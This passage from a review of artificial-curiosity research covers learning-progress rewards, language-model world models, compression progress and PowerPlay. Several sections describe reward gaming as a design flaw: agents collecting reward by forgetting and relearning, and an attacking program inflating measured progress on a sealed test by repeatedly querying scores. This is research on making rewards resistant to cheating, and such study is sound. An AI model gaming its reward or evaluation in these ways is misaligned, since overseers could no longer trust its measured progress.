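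These studies infer what people want by fitting mathematical models to their choices, but several versions of learning progress can fit similar choices. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to tell these versions apart. People also differ, and *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) warns that group averages can mix up the mechanisms behind individual behavior.

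*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes two competing explanations of curiosity. In the older one, curiosity comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge, and in the newer one, it comes from expecting to learn something. The paper finds that expected effort does not affect curiosity. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of learning progress as a rate, which implies that the same knowledge should be less attractive when it takes longer to get.

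### Tests with language models

A language model can serve as a world model if someone describes a situation and an action in words and asks it what happens next. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, tried this with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, in a text game. Water makes seeds grow, a grown plant feeds a small young animal, and two grown plants feed a large one. The world model's weights stayed fixed. It improved through a list of hypotheses about the game in its prompt, which a second copy of Phi-3-mini kept rewriting. A separate small network played the game to collect evidence, and Levy and colleagues gave it one of three intrinsic rewards:

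- Prediction error: the negative logarithm of the probability that the world model gave to what happened.
- Progress per event: the absolute change in that log probability between the previous hypotheses and the current ones.
- Progress per group: the same change, averaged over time within six hand-made groups of events, such as growing a plant.

The table shows how well the world model predicted the three hardest kinds of event as training progressed. A score of 0 means its predictions were no better than without hypotheses, and 1 means they were perfect.

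| What guided the player | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Progress per group | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Progress per event | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Random actions | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Prediction error did best, although the results for progress per group varied widely between runs. Progress per event did worse than acting at random. Most of its rewards were exactly zero, and the player spent its time walking from object to object. One likely reason is that the hypotheses changed in jumps. Late in training, the program tried five rewrites per round and accepted only about 2% of them. When the hypotheses stay the same, so do the predictions, and measured progress is zero however much remains to be learned.

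The game also suited prediction error unusually well. Each action has a fixed outcome, so there was no noise to attract the player. Levy and colleagues add that the more complex events have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so the error happened to be highest where the player needed to go. They do not expect this to hold in richer environments.

A different approach removes the wait for training. Language models and similar networks can learn in context, so their predictions improve as they receive more observations, while their weights stay the same. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues used such a network to reward a separate policy for collecting informative data. For each environment, they first trained a separate Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on random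 actions in many variants of that environment, and then froze it. They did not use a general language model.

To measure progress, they compare the probability the frozen network gave an observation before it entered the record with the probability it would give the same result if the agent now repeated the action. For example, a coin might have either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. Before the first toss, heads has a probability of ½. After one head, the network gives heads a probability of 1 on a repeat, so the progress is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit, exactly the information gained. For a coin known to be fair, the probability is ½ both times and the progress is zero.

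They also tested a reward that compares the network's predictions of all later observations with and without a given observation. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the true information gain, and the repeat-the-action reward is an upper bound.

Both progress rewards worked in tasks where the result of an action depends on a hidden rule but not on what the agent did before. In one version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the policy had eight guesses to find one of 279,936 codes. Without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as training the policy directly on finding the code. Elmoznino and colleagues then picked one color per game and replaced it with a random color in every guess before calculating the feedback. With this noise, the policy rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, but both progress rewards still led to good results. In another task, policies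 rewarded for progress learned to avoid the noisy parts of a map and did as well as one trained directly on the final test.

The method breaks down where actions change the state of the world. For example, an agent might open a door and walk into the next room. Measuring what the agent learned would require the network to predict the action's outcome in the old room again, using its new knowledge. But adding the action to the record again makes the network predict what happens in the new room. Both its knowledge and its situation have changed, and its predictions offer no general way to separate the two effects.

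The forward-looking reward can still be calculated, but it no longer measures only learning. If a trapdoor drops the agent into a random room, seeing which room it landed in helps it predict the next observation, even when it already knows every rule of the building. The agent would therefore get reward for random events that affect later observations. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward based on a finite number of such predictions matches the true information gain in all environments of this kind. They ran no experiments in these environments, so it is unclear how badly the mismatch would mislead an agent in practice.

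Even in the favorable tasks, the network learned from random actions. A curious policy produces quite different records, and the network's predictions may be less reliable on them. Improvement from context also tends to level off as the record grows, and Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a long-lived agent may need to update its weights from time to time. Amayuelas and colleagues call an agent curious only if what it has learned remains available after the observations have left its context window. Written hypotheses like those in WorldLLM could meet that condition, but the frozen Transformer begins every episode with an empty record.

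## Rewarding compression progress

In the formal theory that Schmidhuber published between 2006 and 2010, an agent stores everything it has ever observed and done, and earns intrinsic reward whenever it finds a shorter way to encode that history. The stored history lets the agent check whether it understands past experience better now than it did at the time, which an agent that starts every episode with an empty record cannot do. *Driven by Compression Progress* roughly estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input, at about 100,000 bits per second, in half of its synapses if each held 6 bits.

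### Counting bits

The theory rates a model p by its code length C(p, h), the number of bits it takes to store the model plus the corrections that recover the history h exactly:

C(p, h) = bits for p + bits for the corrections to p's predictions of h.

When learning turns an old model into a new one, the intrinsic reward is the number of bits saved:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Suppose an agent has watched a lamp for 1,000 steps. The lamp lights up at every second step, except that it stays dark at every hundredth. At one bit per step, the raw record takes 1,000 bits. A rule also takes up space, and the rule sizes used below, 60 and 90 bits, are invented. Each exception to a rule takes about 10 bits, which is enough to identify one step in 1,000.

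| What the agent stores | Model | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, step by step | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lamp, "lit at every second step" | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Lamp, "lit at every second step except every hundredth" | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Fair coin, toss by toss | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fair coin, all tosses memorized in the model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The agent receives a reward of 840 bits for discovering the first rule and another 70 for adding the exception. It receives nothing for memorizing the coin tosses, because that only moves 1,000 bits from the corrections to the model.

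Statisticians call the preference for the smallest total the minimum description length principle, and use it to keep models from fitting noise. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot whose world model is a three-dimensional simulation. Adding a polygon reduces the total only if it saves more bits in corrections than the polygon takes to describe.

The model's predictions can be probabilistic. An efficient code uses −log₂ q bits for an event the model gave probability q. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model with the right probability can store 1,000 tosses in about 469 bits, plus a few bits to state the bias. Learning the odds therefore counts as compression, as it counted as information gain in the 1995 agent, but information gain does not usually count the size of the model.

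As with learning progress, the agent must test the old and new models on the same data, here because new observations take up space. Another 1,000 tosses of a fair coin make the record 1,000 bits longer under any model. If the agent compared the old model on the old history with the new model on the longer one, those tosses alone would reduce its reward by 1,000 bits.

### The shortest program

The lower limit on the code length is the Kolmogorov complexity K(h), the length of the shortest program that outputs the history on a given computer. No general method can find that program. An agent may keep finding shorter programs, but in general it cannot tell whether it has reached the shortest. Viteri and colleagues define an idealized learner that uses the same two-part code length, with one shortest possible program describing the model and another describing the history given the model.

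A very short program may also take far too long to run. Schmidhuber therefore proposes a second measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time τ:

C(p, h) = length of p + log₂ τ.

Here p is a complete program that outputs the history, including any corrections. Halving the running time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. An agent is therefore rewarded for finding a faster way to compute what it already knows, but gets no reward for a program that is 20 bits shorter and takes about a million (2²⁰) times as long.

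The digits of π show how much compression depends on the kind of model. A decimal digit takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the first 1,000 digits take about 3,322 bits. A simple statistical predictor does no better than chance on them, so it saves nothing. If a program that calculates π takes 800 bits, finding it saves about 2,500 bits. The first million digits take about 3.3 million bits to store directly, but the program needs only about ten more bits than before to specify where to stop.

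Schmidhuber states as fact that every finite sequence occurs in π as often as it would in random digits. Mathematicians suspect this but have not proved it. According to Eurasia Review's article *Pi*, every possible 13-digit sequence appears within the first 294.4 trillion digits, but this does not settle the question for longer sequences. Schmidhuber's example requires only that simple statistics fail to compress the digits in practice.

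An agent that searches through programs could make a large discovery in the digits of π, but the search may take a long time, and the agent may earn no reward until it succeeds.

### Adding up the rewards

Suppose the history stays fixed while the agent improves its model from p₀ to p₁ and so on up to p_T. The total reward is

[C(p₀, h) − C(p₁, h)] + [C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)] + … + [C(p_{T−1}, h) − C(p_T, h)] = C(p₀, h) − C(p_T, h).

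This is a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate code lengths cancel, as the intermediate errors did for learning progress. For the lamp, 840 + 70 = 1,000 − 90. The total cannot exceed C(p₀, h) − K(h), so an agent that stops collecting new experience eventually runs out of reward.

The cancellation is incomplete when the history grows. Let h_t be the history at step t, on which the agent compares its previous model with its new one. The rewards then add up to

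C(p₀, h₁) + Σ [C(p_t, h_{t+1}) − C(p_t, h_t)] − C(p_T, h_T),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. The terms before the final minus sign give the number of bits the observations took up when they arrived, using the model the agent had at the time. The last term is what the whole history takes up now. A fair coin toss costs one bit on arrival and one bit forever after, so it contributes nothing.

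Suppose instead that each new red box takes 1,000 bits to encode at first and 100 once the model has learned its pattern. Each box then yields a reward of 900 bits, and the total has no upper limit as long as the agent keeps finding boxes with new patterns. If all the boxes share one pattern, later ones take only 100 bits when they arrive, and the reward stops. A growing history therefore makes unlimited reward possible, but only if it keeps adding regularities that the model has not yet learned. The agent might create these itself, for example by encrypting data and later discovering the key.

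### Forgetting and relearning

Schmidhuber's general formula allows other ways of turning two code lengths into a reward, and calls the difference the most obvious one. A designer might prefer to reward improvements and ignore setbacks:

r⁺ = max(0, C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)).

If the reward ignores setbacks, an agent that has reduced the lamp record to 90 bits can forget the exception, which takes the record back to 160 bits, and then relearn it for a reward of 70 bits. It can do this repeatedly. With the signed difference, forgetting brings a penalty of 70 bits and relearning a reward of 70 bits, so the cycle has no net reward. If the agent discounts later rewards, the cycle produces a small net loss because the penalty comes first. The absolute values that Chartouny and colleagues propose for learning progress would reward both steps, for a total of 140 bits per cycle.

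Signed reward prevents an agent from gaining by forgetting and relearning only if the test covers what the agent has forgotten. An agent that tests its models only on recent observations can forget the lamp without penalty while it watches something else, then return to the lamp and collect the reward for relearning it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that such a system may fail to detect a decline in performance on older parts of the history.

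Testing on the whole history solves this problem but takes a lot of computation. If an agent compared two models on its entire past after each of a million steps, it would have to make about a trillion predictions. In 2006, Schmidhuber knew of no experiment that had used such a measure, and the systems he reviewed in 2010 still used only part of the history. He suggests leaving some of the learning and testing to occasional "sleep" phases.

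### Progress on a sealed test

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, replace the agent's history with fixed test data that the agent cannot choose, alter or train on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it. Let E(θ) be the expected loss of model θ on this data, where the loss on each case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The reward for each update is the decrease in E(θ), which is negative if the loss rises. The total reward is therefore the first value of E(θ) minus the last, so the agent cannot collect a large total unless its model has improved.

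In practice the test consists of a limited number of cases, n. Suppose that for every model the agent could reach, the average loss on these cases is within Δ of the true value. Then

measured total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

The intermediate measurements cancel when the progress is summed, so only errors in the first and last measurements affect the total. The first can be too high by at most Δ and the last too low by at most Δ, so the total can be inflated by at most 2Δ, regardless of the number of updates.

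The size of Δ depends on how many models the agent could reach. For N models and losses between 0 and R, a standard statistical result gives

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With losses up to 4.6, 1,000 possible models and 512 cases, 2Δ is at most about 0.94 with 95% probability, and 100 times as many cases reduce that to 0.09. If the model is a neural network large enough to memorize the test, Δ may be so large that the guarantee is worthless.

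Mittal and Gupta verified the core of the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They checked the telescoping sum, the 2Δ bound and a limit on how much reward random data can ever provide. For the 2Δ bound, they assumed that the test is accurate to within Δ and did not formalize the statistical argument behind the formula for Δ.

They also tried the reward on 24 kinds of grid puzzles with a learnable rule and 8 kinds that were pure noise. A scheduler chose which kind to train on next, and the researchers varied the reward it received. The table includes two baselines without such a reward, one choosing uniformly among all the puzzles and the other among only the learnable ones.

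| What guided the choice | Accuracy | Training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable puzzles only | 39.1% | 0% |
| Signed progress on the sealed test | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Uniform choice | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| RND | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Prediction error with an inverse model | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |

Rewarding prediction error drew the agent to noise. Rewarding signed progress avoided this, but it beat choosing puzzles uniformly at random by only 1.1 percentage points. Even perfect knowledge of which puzzles were noise added only 1.5 points, so there was little to gain.

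Mittal and Gupta showed the advantage of the sealed test more clearly by removing its protections one at a time. In a test of forgetting and relearning, the model ended slightly worse than it began. Its gains and losses summed to −0.07, but a reward that counted only the gains reached 1.42. Measured progress was about 29 on the agent's own training data and 0.7 on the sealed test. When they trained a model directly on a test of 24 cases, it appeared to improve by 2.39 while its true performance fell by 1.50.

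Keeping the test cases secret is not enough either. An attacking program that saw only its scores on a 200-case test, and could request up to 8,000 scores, inflated its apparent progress by 3.24. This exceeded the calculated limit of 1.64 because the attack had found models for which the test was no longer accurate to within Δ. Rounding the scores before releasing them stopped the attack.

This reward ignores the size of the model, so it is closer to learning progress than to Schmidhuber's full measure. It also measures progress on the test instead of on the growing history, so the total reward can never exceed the initial loss, and the agent earns nothing for a discovery that doesn't help on the test. The reward protects against cheating, but it also sets a fixed end point, which an open-ended learner isn't supposed to have.

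### Predicting the next breakthrough

An agent can measure compression progress, like learning progress, only after it has done the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They append a new object to the agent's compressed history, treat the result as one string, and consider how its shortest available description shrinks as the agent uses more computation. The description's length falls in sudden drops separated by flat stretches.

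They prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one. If the last drop came from a model of m bits, and the search has since reached models of t bits without success, the chance is roughly

2^−(t−m),

up to a factor that depends on the length of the string. Ten bits without progress would make it about 1 in 1,000 before that factor.

The proof relies on counting strings. If a description takes k bits and m of them describe structure, the other k − m bits are random, so about 2^(k−m) strings fit the pattern. A later drop requires at least t bits of structure, so at most about 2^(k−t) strings can have one. Strings with no later drop therefore outnumber those with one by about 2^(t−m) to one.

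An agent should therefore favor whatever produced the most recent breakthrough. The size of that breakthrough hardly matters in the theory, although many practical systems use the size of recent gains. The result holds if the world is more likely to contain short strings, or strings with short programs. But if strings that take long to compute are very unlikely, the chance of another breakthrough is close to zero from the start.

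No real agent could use this formula directly, because it measures time by the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report the same trends in experiments with three simple types of program, each able in principle to carry out any computation.

### Beauty, science, music and jokes

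Schmidhuber claims that compression progress also explains much of what people enjoy. In his theory, a thing is beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it in few bits, and interesting while that number is falling. If B is the negative of the number of bits, interestingness is the rate of change of B, dB/dt. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen is easy to encode and therefore beautiful to them, but it becomes boring once they have nothing more to learn from it.

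Physics fits this account well. Newton's law of gravity is a short program that saves many bits in any record of falling objects, and Einstein's theory saves more by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber thinks artists follow the same drive, though he notes that scientists state the regularity they have found, while people who enjoy a painting may not know what they have learned. In music, listeners should prefer somewhat familiar songs to one they have just heard ten times or one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. He also says that people who have studied the rules of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than others do.

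Schmidhuber's example of a joke is that organisms are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing, mating. The reader expects another F, so the last word takes extra bits to store. Then the reader thinks of the missing F-word, the ending fits the pattern, and its description gets shorter. According to the theory, the fun comes from saving those bits. The theory also correctly implies that ending the list with "Tuesday" would be just as surprising but less funny, and that the joke gets weaker when repeated. This interpretation of the joke is plausible, but it isn't a measurement, because nobody can count the bits in a reader's head.

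The theory has more difficulty explaining why someone may still enjoy a favorite song on the hundredth play, when they know every note and have little left to compress. Schmidhuber considers the related case of a song that reminds a listener of a first kiss, and excludes it because that pleasure comes from external reward. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, since any pleasure without learning could be attributed to external reward. This leaves the narrower claim that people enjoy learning new patterns, which explains only part of the appeal of music.

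Most experimental evidence in this literature concerns attention and choice. In 2005, Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti found that a measure equivalent to the 1995 information-gain reward explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. The studies by Ten, Poli and their colleagues measured which activities people chose and how long they continued them. *Driven by Compression Progress* proposes a more direct test, in which people predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding the task is. If the theory is right, the ratings should be highest while predictions are improving fastest, and fall to zero once the predictions are perfect or have stopped improving.

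## Agents that invent their own problems: betting games and PowerPlay

The curious agents that Schmidhuber built up to 1995 chose their own actions, but they always had to predict what they would observe next, sometimes down to every pixel. Between 1997 and 2002 he built a system that could pose questions about one aspect of what happens and ignore the rest. It states each question as a program. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* gives the example of asking whether storage cell 15 will contain the number 5 if a certain program runs until it reaches a special stop instruction. Such a program can act on the environment, process observations or only do arithmetic.

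### Betting on experiments

Two learning programs of the same design, which Schmidhuber calls the left brain and the right brain, bet reward on the outcomes of these experiments. One proposes an experiment and predicts the result. The other can decline the bet or accept it by making a contrary prediction. If it accepts, the system runs the experiment, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Each program uses reinforcement learning to increase its own reward.

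A learner that believes its prediction has a probability p of being right expects to gain

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

from a bet. Suppose one learner is 90% sure that the switch will light the lamp, and the other is 90% sure that it won't. Both expect to gain 0.8, so the bet goes ahead. The loser learns from the result, and once both learners give the same answer they have nothing left to bet on.

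A learner that knows a coin is fair expects to gain 2 × ½ − 1 = 0 from betting on a toss. It does better to refuse, because running the experiment takes time it could spend on profitable bets. An overconfident learner might accept, but it would win half of these bets and lose half, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to strengthen. Schmidhuber (1999) explains in *Artificial curiosity based on discovering novel algorithmic predictability through coevolution* that the right to refuse steers the game toward questions on which both sides have confident but different opinions.

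Schmidhuber reports that behavior in the experiments developed in several stages, both with and without external reward, and that later programs reused simpler ones the system had already learned. In one simulation, the game also helped the system collect external reward faster. But he adds that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent do worse.

If both learners in the game hold the same mistaken belief, they never bet on it and so never correct it. The rewards are also a poor measure of whether the pair is becoming more competent, because they always sum to zero. And nothing in the design stops a learner from losing an old skill while it acquires a new one.

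### Experiments with yes-or-no answers

Vincent Herrmann, Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber returned to this kind of question in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, but with a controller and a world model instead of two equal opponents. The controller designs an experiment by generating the weights of a small neural network. Before the experiment runs, the world model predicts from these weights whether the answer will be yes or no.

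Their first test used a simulated flat field in which fixed forces push a moving agent. The experiment network steers the agent for up to 100 steps and then computes the answer from the agent's position and velocity. For example, an experiment might test whether steering a certain way for 20 steps leaves the agent on the left. The controller's reward increases with the world model's error and falls by 0.1 for each step. Rewarding error is safe here because the field contains no randomness.

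Reaching a goal in the field was worth 100 points, but the training method gave the controller no information about where the goal was, so it could reach the goal only as a by-product of exploration. Over 30 runs, each with its own field, the curious controller reached the goal more often per step than random experiments did. Without the intrinsic reward, in most runs it never reached the goal. The curious controller's experiments averaged 22.9 steps and the random ones 50, so the researchers also tried random experiments averaging 20 steps. These did about as well as the longer ones, so the difference in length does not explain the result.

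As training went on, the controller designed longer experiments even though every extra step reduced its reward. The world model's accuracy on these experiments also rose compared with its accuracy on random ones. This probably happened because the controller was running out of short experiments with surprising answers.

A second test had no environment at all. Each experiment was a network with three hidden neurons and no inputs, which ran until it switched itself off and gave an answer. The reward was information gain, measured by how much training on the new result changed the world model's predictions for all the experiments on record:

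R = (1/N) Σ D_KL(M_after ‖ M_before),

where N is the number of experiments, the sum runs over all of them, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After a short initial phase, this reward fell steadily. Part of the decline is automatic, because each new result makes up a smaller share of a growing record and changes the model less. The falling reward is therefore not clear evidence that the controller was running out of good questions.

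### How PowerPlay works

PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, makes the invented problems explicit and tests whether old skills survive. It trains a solver, which can be an ordinary program or a neural network. In Schmidhuber's general definition, a task has four parts:

- an input I that tells the solver which task it faces
- a program J that checks the result
- a limit t on the number of steps
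- a limit n on the size of the solver

The solver passes if it is shorter than n bits and produces a result that satisfies J within t steps. The step limit also ensures that the test ends even if the solver fails.

After i − 1 rounds, PowerPlay has a solver s_{i−1} and a list of solved tasks T_1, …, T_{i−1}. It then searches for a pair consisting of a new task T and a changed solver q that meets three conditions:

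1. The old solver s_{i−1} fails T.
2. The new solver q solves T.
3. The new solver q also solves T_1, …, T_{i−1}.

The first pair to meet these conditions becomes T_i and s_i, and the next round begins. Searching for a task and a solver together can succeed much sooner than searching for a solver alone, because PowerPlay can choose an easy task.

Each candidate in the search is a program that has to do three jobs within a limited time.

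**Task invention.** The program writes a new task, such as steering a robot arm to a given position without bumping into anything, or recognizing a cow in a particular image. The task can also be an old one with a tighter limit on steps or size, so that a more efficient solution counts as progress. The designer can require a minimum improvement to avoid an endless series of tiny speed-ups.

The program modifies the old solver, often changing only a few bits or weights. It can use standard learning algorithms to do this.

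**Correctness demonstration.** The program shows that the pair meets the three conditions, which is often the step that takes the most computation. The simplest way is to run the new solver on every old task, but PowerPlay can also record which parts of the solver each task uses. If a change affects two weights that only 30 of 1,000 old tasks depend on, 30 tests are enough. It can also freeze all the old parts and only add new ones. In the most general version, the program searches for a mathematical proof that the conditions hold.

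Rerunning old tasks works only if the environment behaves as it did before. In a noisy or changing world, PowerPlay instead replays the recorded observations and checks that the new solver responds with the same actions. This guarantees that the solver has kept its old behavior, but not that the behavior still achieves its goal.

### An example with three tasks

Suppose a solver answers 0 or 1 for any whole number from 0 to 9, and starts with the rule "always 0". Each task pairs a number with a required answer. The table shows some pairs that a search might try.

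| Round | New task | Changed rule | Old rule on the new task | Changed rule on earlier tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 → 1 | always 1 | fails | none to test | accepted |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | always 1 | succeeds | not tested | rejected |
| 2 | 2 → 0 | always 0 | fails | fails 7 → 1 | rejected |
| 2 | 2 → 0 | 1 from 5 upward | fails | succeeds | accepted |
| 3 | 8 → 1 | 1 from 5 upward | succeeds | not tested | rejected |
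| 3 | 6 → 0 | 1 from 7 upward | fails | succeeds | accepted |

In the third round, PowerPlay rejects 8 → 1 because the rule it learned for 7 and 2 already covers that case. A new task must be one that the solver's current rule gets wrong. After the third task, the boundary must lie between 6 and 7, so moving it can no longer solve anything new. A fourth task such as 9 → 0 needs a more complicated rule with two boundaries, like "1 for 7 and 8 only".

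The example also shows that a task can be arbitrary, since nothing about the number 6 makes 0 the right answer. PowerPlay accepts the task because the old rule gave a different answer and the new rule can be made to give 0.

### The search order

PowerPlay's full title is *Training an Increasingly General Problem Solver by Continually Searching for the Simplest Still Unsolvable Problem*. The "simplest" problem is the one that takes the least computation to find. One version uses universal search, a method introduced by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. A candidate program of L bits gets a fraction 2^−L of the total time limit. If no candidate succeeds, the search doubles the limit and tries again.

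Suppose a 10-bit program needs 1,000 steps to invent a task, change the solver and demonstrate success, while a 12-bit program needs 100. With a total limit of 2¹⁹ steps, the shorter program gets 512 steps, which is not enough, and the longer one gets 128, which is. PowerPlay therefore accepts the longer program's task. In general, a program that needs f steps succeeds once the limit reaches f × 2^L, so the search favors programs with a low value of

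L + log₂ f.

This is the same trade-off between length and running time as in Schmidhuber's second measure of compression. The 10-bit program scores about 20.0 and the 12-bit program about 18.6.

The search is optimal only in the sense that it is slower than the best program by a constant factor, about 2^L for a program of L bits. For 12 bits, that factor is 4,096. For 100 bits it is about 10^30, so PowerPlay can find long programs only if it can build them from parts it already has. It therefore stores successful programs where later candidates can read and call them. If calling a 40-bit routine takes 8 bits, reusing it makes the search about 4 billion (2^32) times faster. Schmidhuber also describes a version that uses evolutionary search, which is less general but easier to build.

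### Allowing some forgetting

The strict version rejects any change that loses an old skill, however much it would gain elsewhere. Schmidhuber's second version accepts a change if it lowers the total cost of all the tasks so far by more than a set amount ε. His example of a cost function is

Cost(s) = L(s) + α Σ [t_s(T) − r(T)],

where L(s) is the size of the solver, t_s(T) is the time it needs for task T, r(T) is the reward for solving the task, and α sets the weight of time against size. An unsolved task counts as taking the maximum time and earns no reward.

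Let α be 1, the maximum time 10, and the reward 12. A task solved in 4 steps contributes 4 − 12 = −8 to the cost, and an unsolved one contributes 10, so forgetting how to solve that task adds 18. PowerPlay can still accept the new solver if it lowers the cost by more than 18 on other tasks, for example by learning two new ones.

This flexibility has a drawback. Suppose the solver can follow either the rule "always 0", which takes 100 bits, or the rule "always 1", which takes 109. Every correct answer takes 4 steps. The search starts with "always 0" and invents one new question per round.

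| Round | Required answer to the new question | Cost of the old rule | Cost of the new rule | Rule after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 110 | 101 | always 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 111 | 102 | always 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 112 | 103 | always 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 113 | 104 | always 0 |

Each change lowers the cost by 9, so PowerPlay accepts it if ε is below 9. But the solver only switches back and forth between two rules, and it could do so forever if the search kept finding these pairs before better ones.

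The strict version cannot return to an earlier solver like this, because each solver s_j fails the next task, T_{j+1}, which every later solver must pass. So if the solver has a fixed size, the strict version must eventually stop. There are only 2^b possible solvers of b bits, so there must be fewer than 2^b rounds. This limit is far too large to matter in practice for a large neural network, and a solver that can keep growing has no such limit.

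### The experiments of 2012

In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (2012), Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tested the method on two neural networks. Both experiments required a new solver to pass all the earlier tasks, which ruled out forgetting.

In Experiment 1, the network labeled points in a square 0 or 1. PowerPlay picked a point and required the opposite of the network's current label. Ordinary training then adjusted the network until it labeled this point and all the earlier ones correctly. PowerPlay could also simplify the network by shrinking its weights. The simplification program was only one bit long, so it received roughly half of the search time, according to Srivastava and colleagues.

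At first, simplification pushed the boundary between the two labels toward a straight line. After a few tasks, a straight line could no longer fit both the old and new labels, so the boundary became curved. It grew more complex as tasks were added, much as the fourth task in the number example requires a second boundary. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a new developmental stage. It shows that easy tasks can run out and force the solver to become more complex. But PowerPlay chose the labels only because they differed from the network's outputs, so the network was not learning anything about the world.

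In Experiment 2, the network had something to act on, a window 81 pixels square that it moved across a photograph of Lugano. It received 25 numbers describing the brightness of the image in the window, with more detail at the center, and could choose the direction and size of each move. It had 80 computation neurons in 20 groups of four, and only the most active neuron in each group could send a signal at any step. A separate neuron ended the run.

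To invent a task, PowerPlay generated a new set of input numbers that stayed constant throughout the run. If the network already stopped by itself on this input, the task was not new. Otherwise, PowerPlay randomly changed a few weights until the network did stop, while still reaching the right final states on all its old tasks. The final state of three designated neurons then became the new task's goal, which later versions of the network had to reproduce. A new skill was a sequence of movements and internal steps that ended in a repeatable state, and it did not have to involve finding anything in the photograph.

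In 8 hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills, or about one every seven minutes. The other 273 were compressions, which reduced either the size of the weights or the number of times the network used its connections, without increasing the other. Over time, the network tended to solve its old tasks with less computation and fewer movements. These figures come from a single run, but Srivastava and colleagues report consistent results in many others.

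The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task, but learning a new skill changed only 2.9 weights on average. New skills therefore mostly reused existing weights. PowerPlay tried changing between 1 and 15 weights at a time, which would average 8 if every number were equally likely. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the lower average to testing time, since a small change usually affects fewer old tasks and is faster to check. Large changes are also more likely to break an old skill.

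### Trivial tasks and postponed tasks

PowerPlay might invent trivial tasks by giving each one its own unused part of the solver, which would make testing quick because the new part would not affect any old task. Schmidhuber argues that this cannot go on forever, because a solver of limited size eventually runs out of unused parts and has to solve several tasks with the same code. He expects code sharing to start much earlier in many systems, because solutions that reuse existing code are often easier to find. The cost-based version can also reward compression directly.

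The reply explains why the solver should become more efficient, but not why its tasks should become more worthwhile. Suppose the solver in the number example could store any table of ten answers. Each new task would fix the answer for one more number. After at most ten tasks, the solver could only find more efficient ways of giving the same answers. It would learn no new answers and would have only ten arbitrary ones stored. It could generalize only if the tasks had something in common, which PowerPlay does not require.

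Noise can create more trivial tasks. Srivastava and colleagues count a noisy version of an old task as a new task, because PowerPlay has no general way to identify which differences are noise. They expect the solver to eventually find a compact way to handle all the versions. Until then, each unfamiliar version may be another easy task.

A second objection is that PowerPlay always picks the task that needs the least computation. After each success, the search starts again with the smallest time limit, so PowerPlay doesn't reach a difficult but useful task until the easier ones have run out. Schmidhuber concedes that many small gains may postpone a large one. He replies that easy tasks should run out soon on general computers such as recurrent networks, because their capacity is limited and each solution also solves many tasks the system has never tried.

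Experiment 1 supports this reply on a small scale, since the network moved beyond straight boundaries after a few tasks. But how soon easy tasks run out depends on how many there are, and a system that can write any computable task has far more of them than one that labels points in a square. Schmidhuber defends the greedy search mainly because people can build it. The ideal agent in his formal theory would plan its learning further ahead, but the known optimal methods for doing this take too much computation. He also warns against letting a general version of PowerPlay run uncontrolled on the internet.

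### Do the skills help with other problems?

The hope behind PowerPlay is that skills from play will later help with tasks that people set. The 2012 experiments did not test this, because they included no external tasks. Srivastava and colleagues left it to future work to test whether a solver that had already run PowerPlay would learn such tasks faster, and under what conditions.

Schmidhuber suggests two ways to use the skills. A person can insert external tasks among the self-invented ones, which should also make related tasks easier to find later. Or a copy of the solver can be the starting point for an external task, and the copy doesn't have to keep its old skills. He notes that neither is guaranteed to help, and that self-invented tasks may even slow the search for a solution to an external one. Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber included an external goal in their force-field experiment,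 but they measured how often exploration happened to reach it, not whether old skills made a new task easier to learn.

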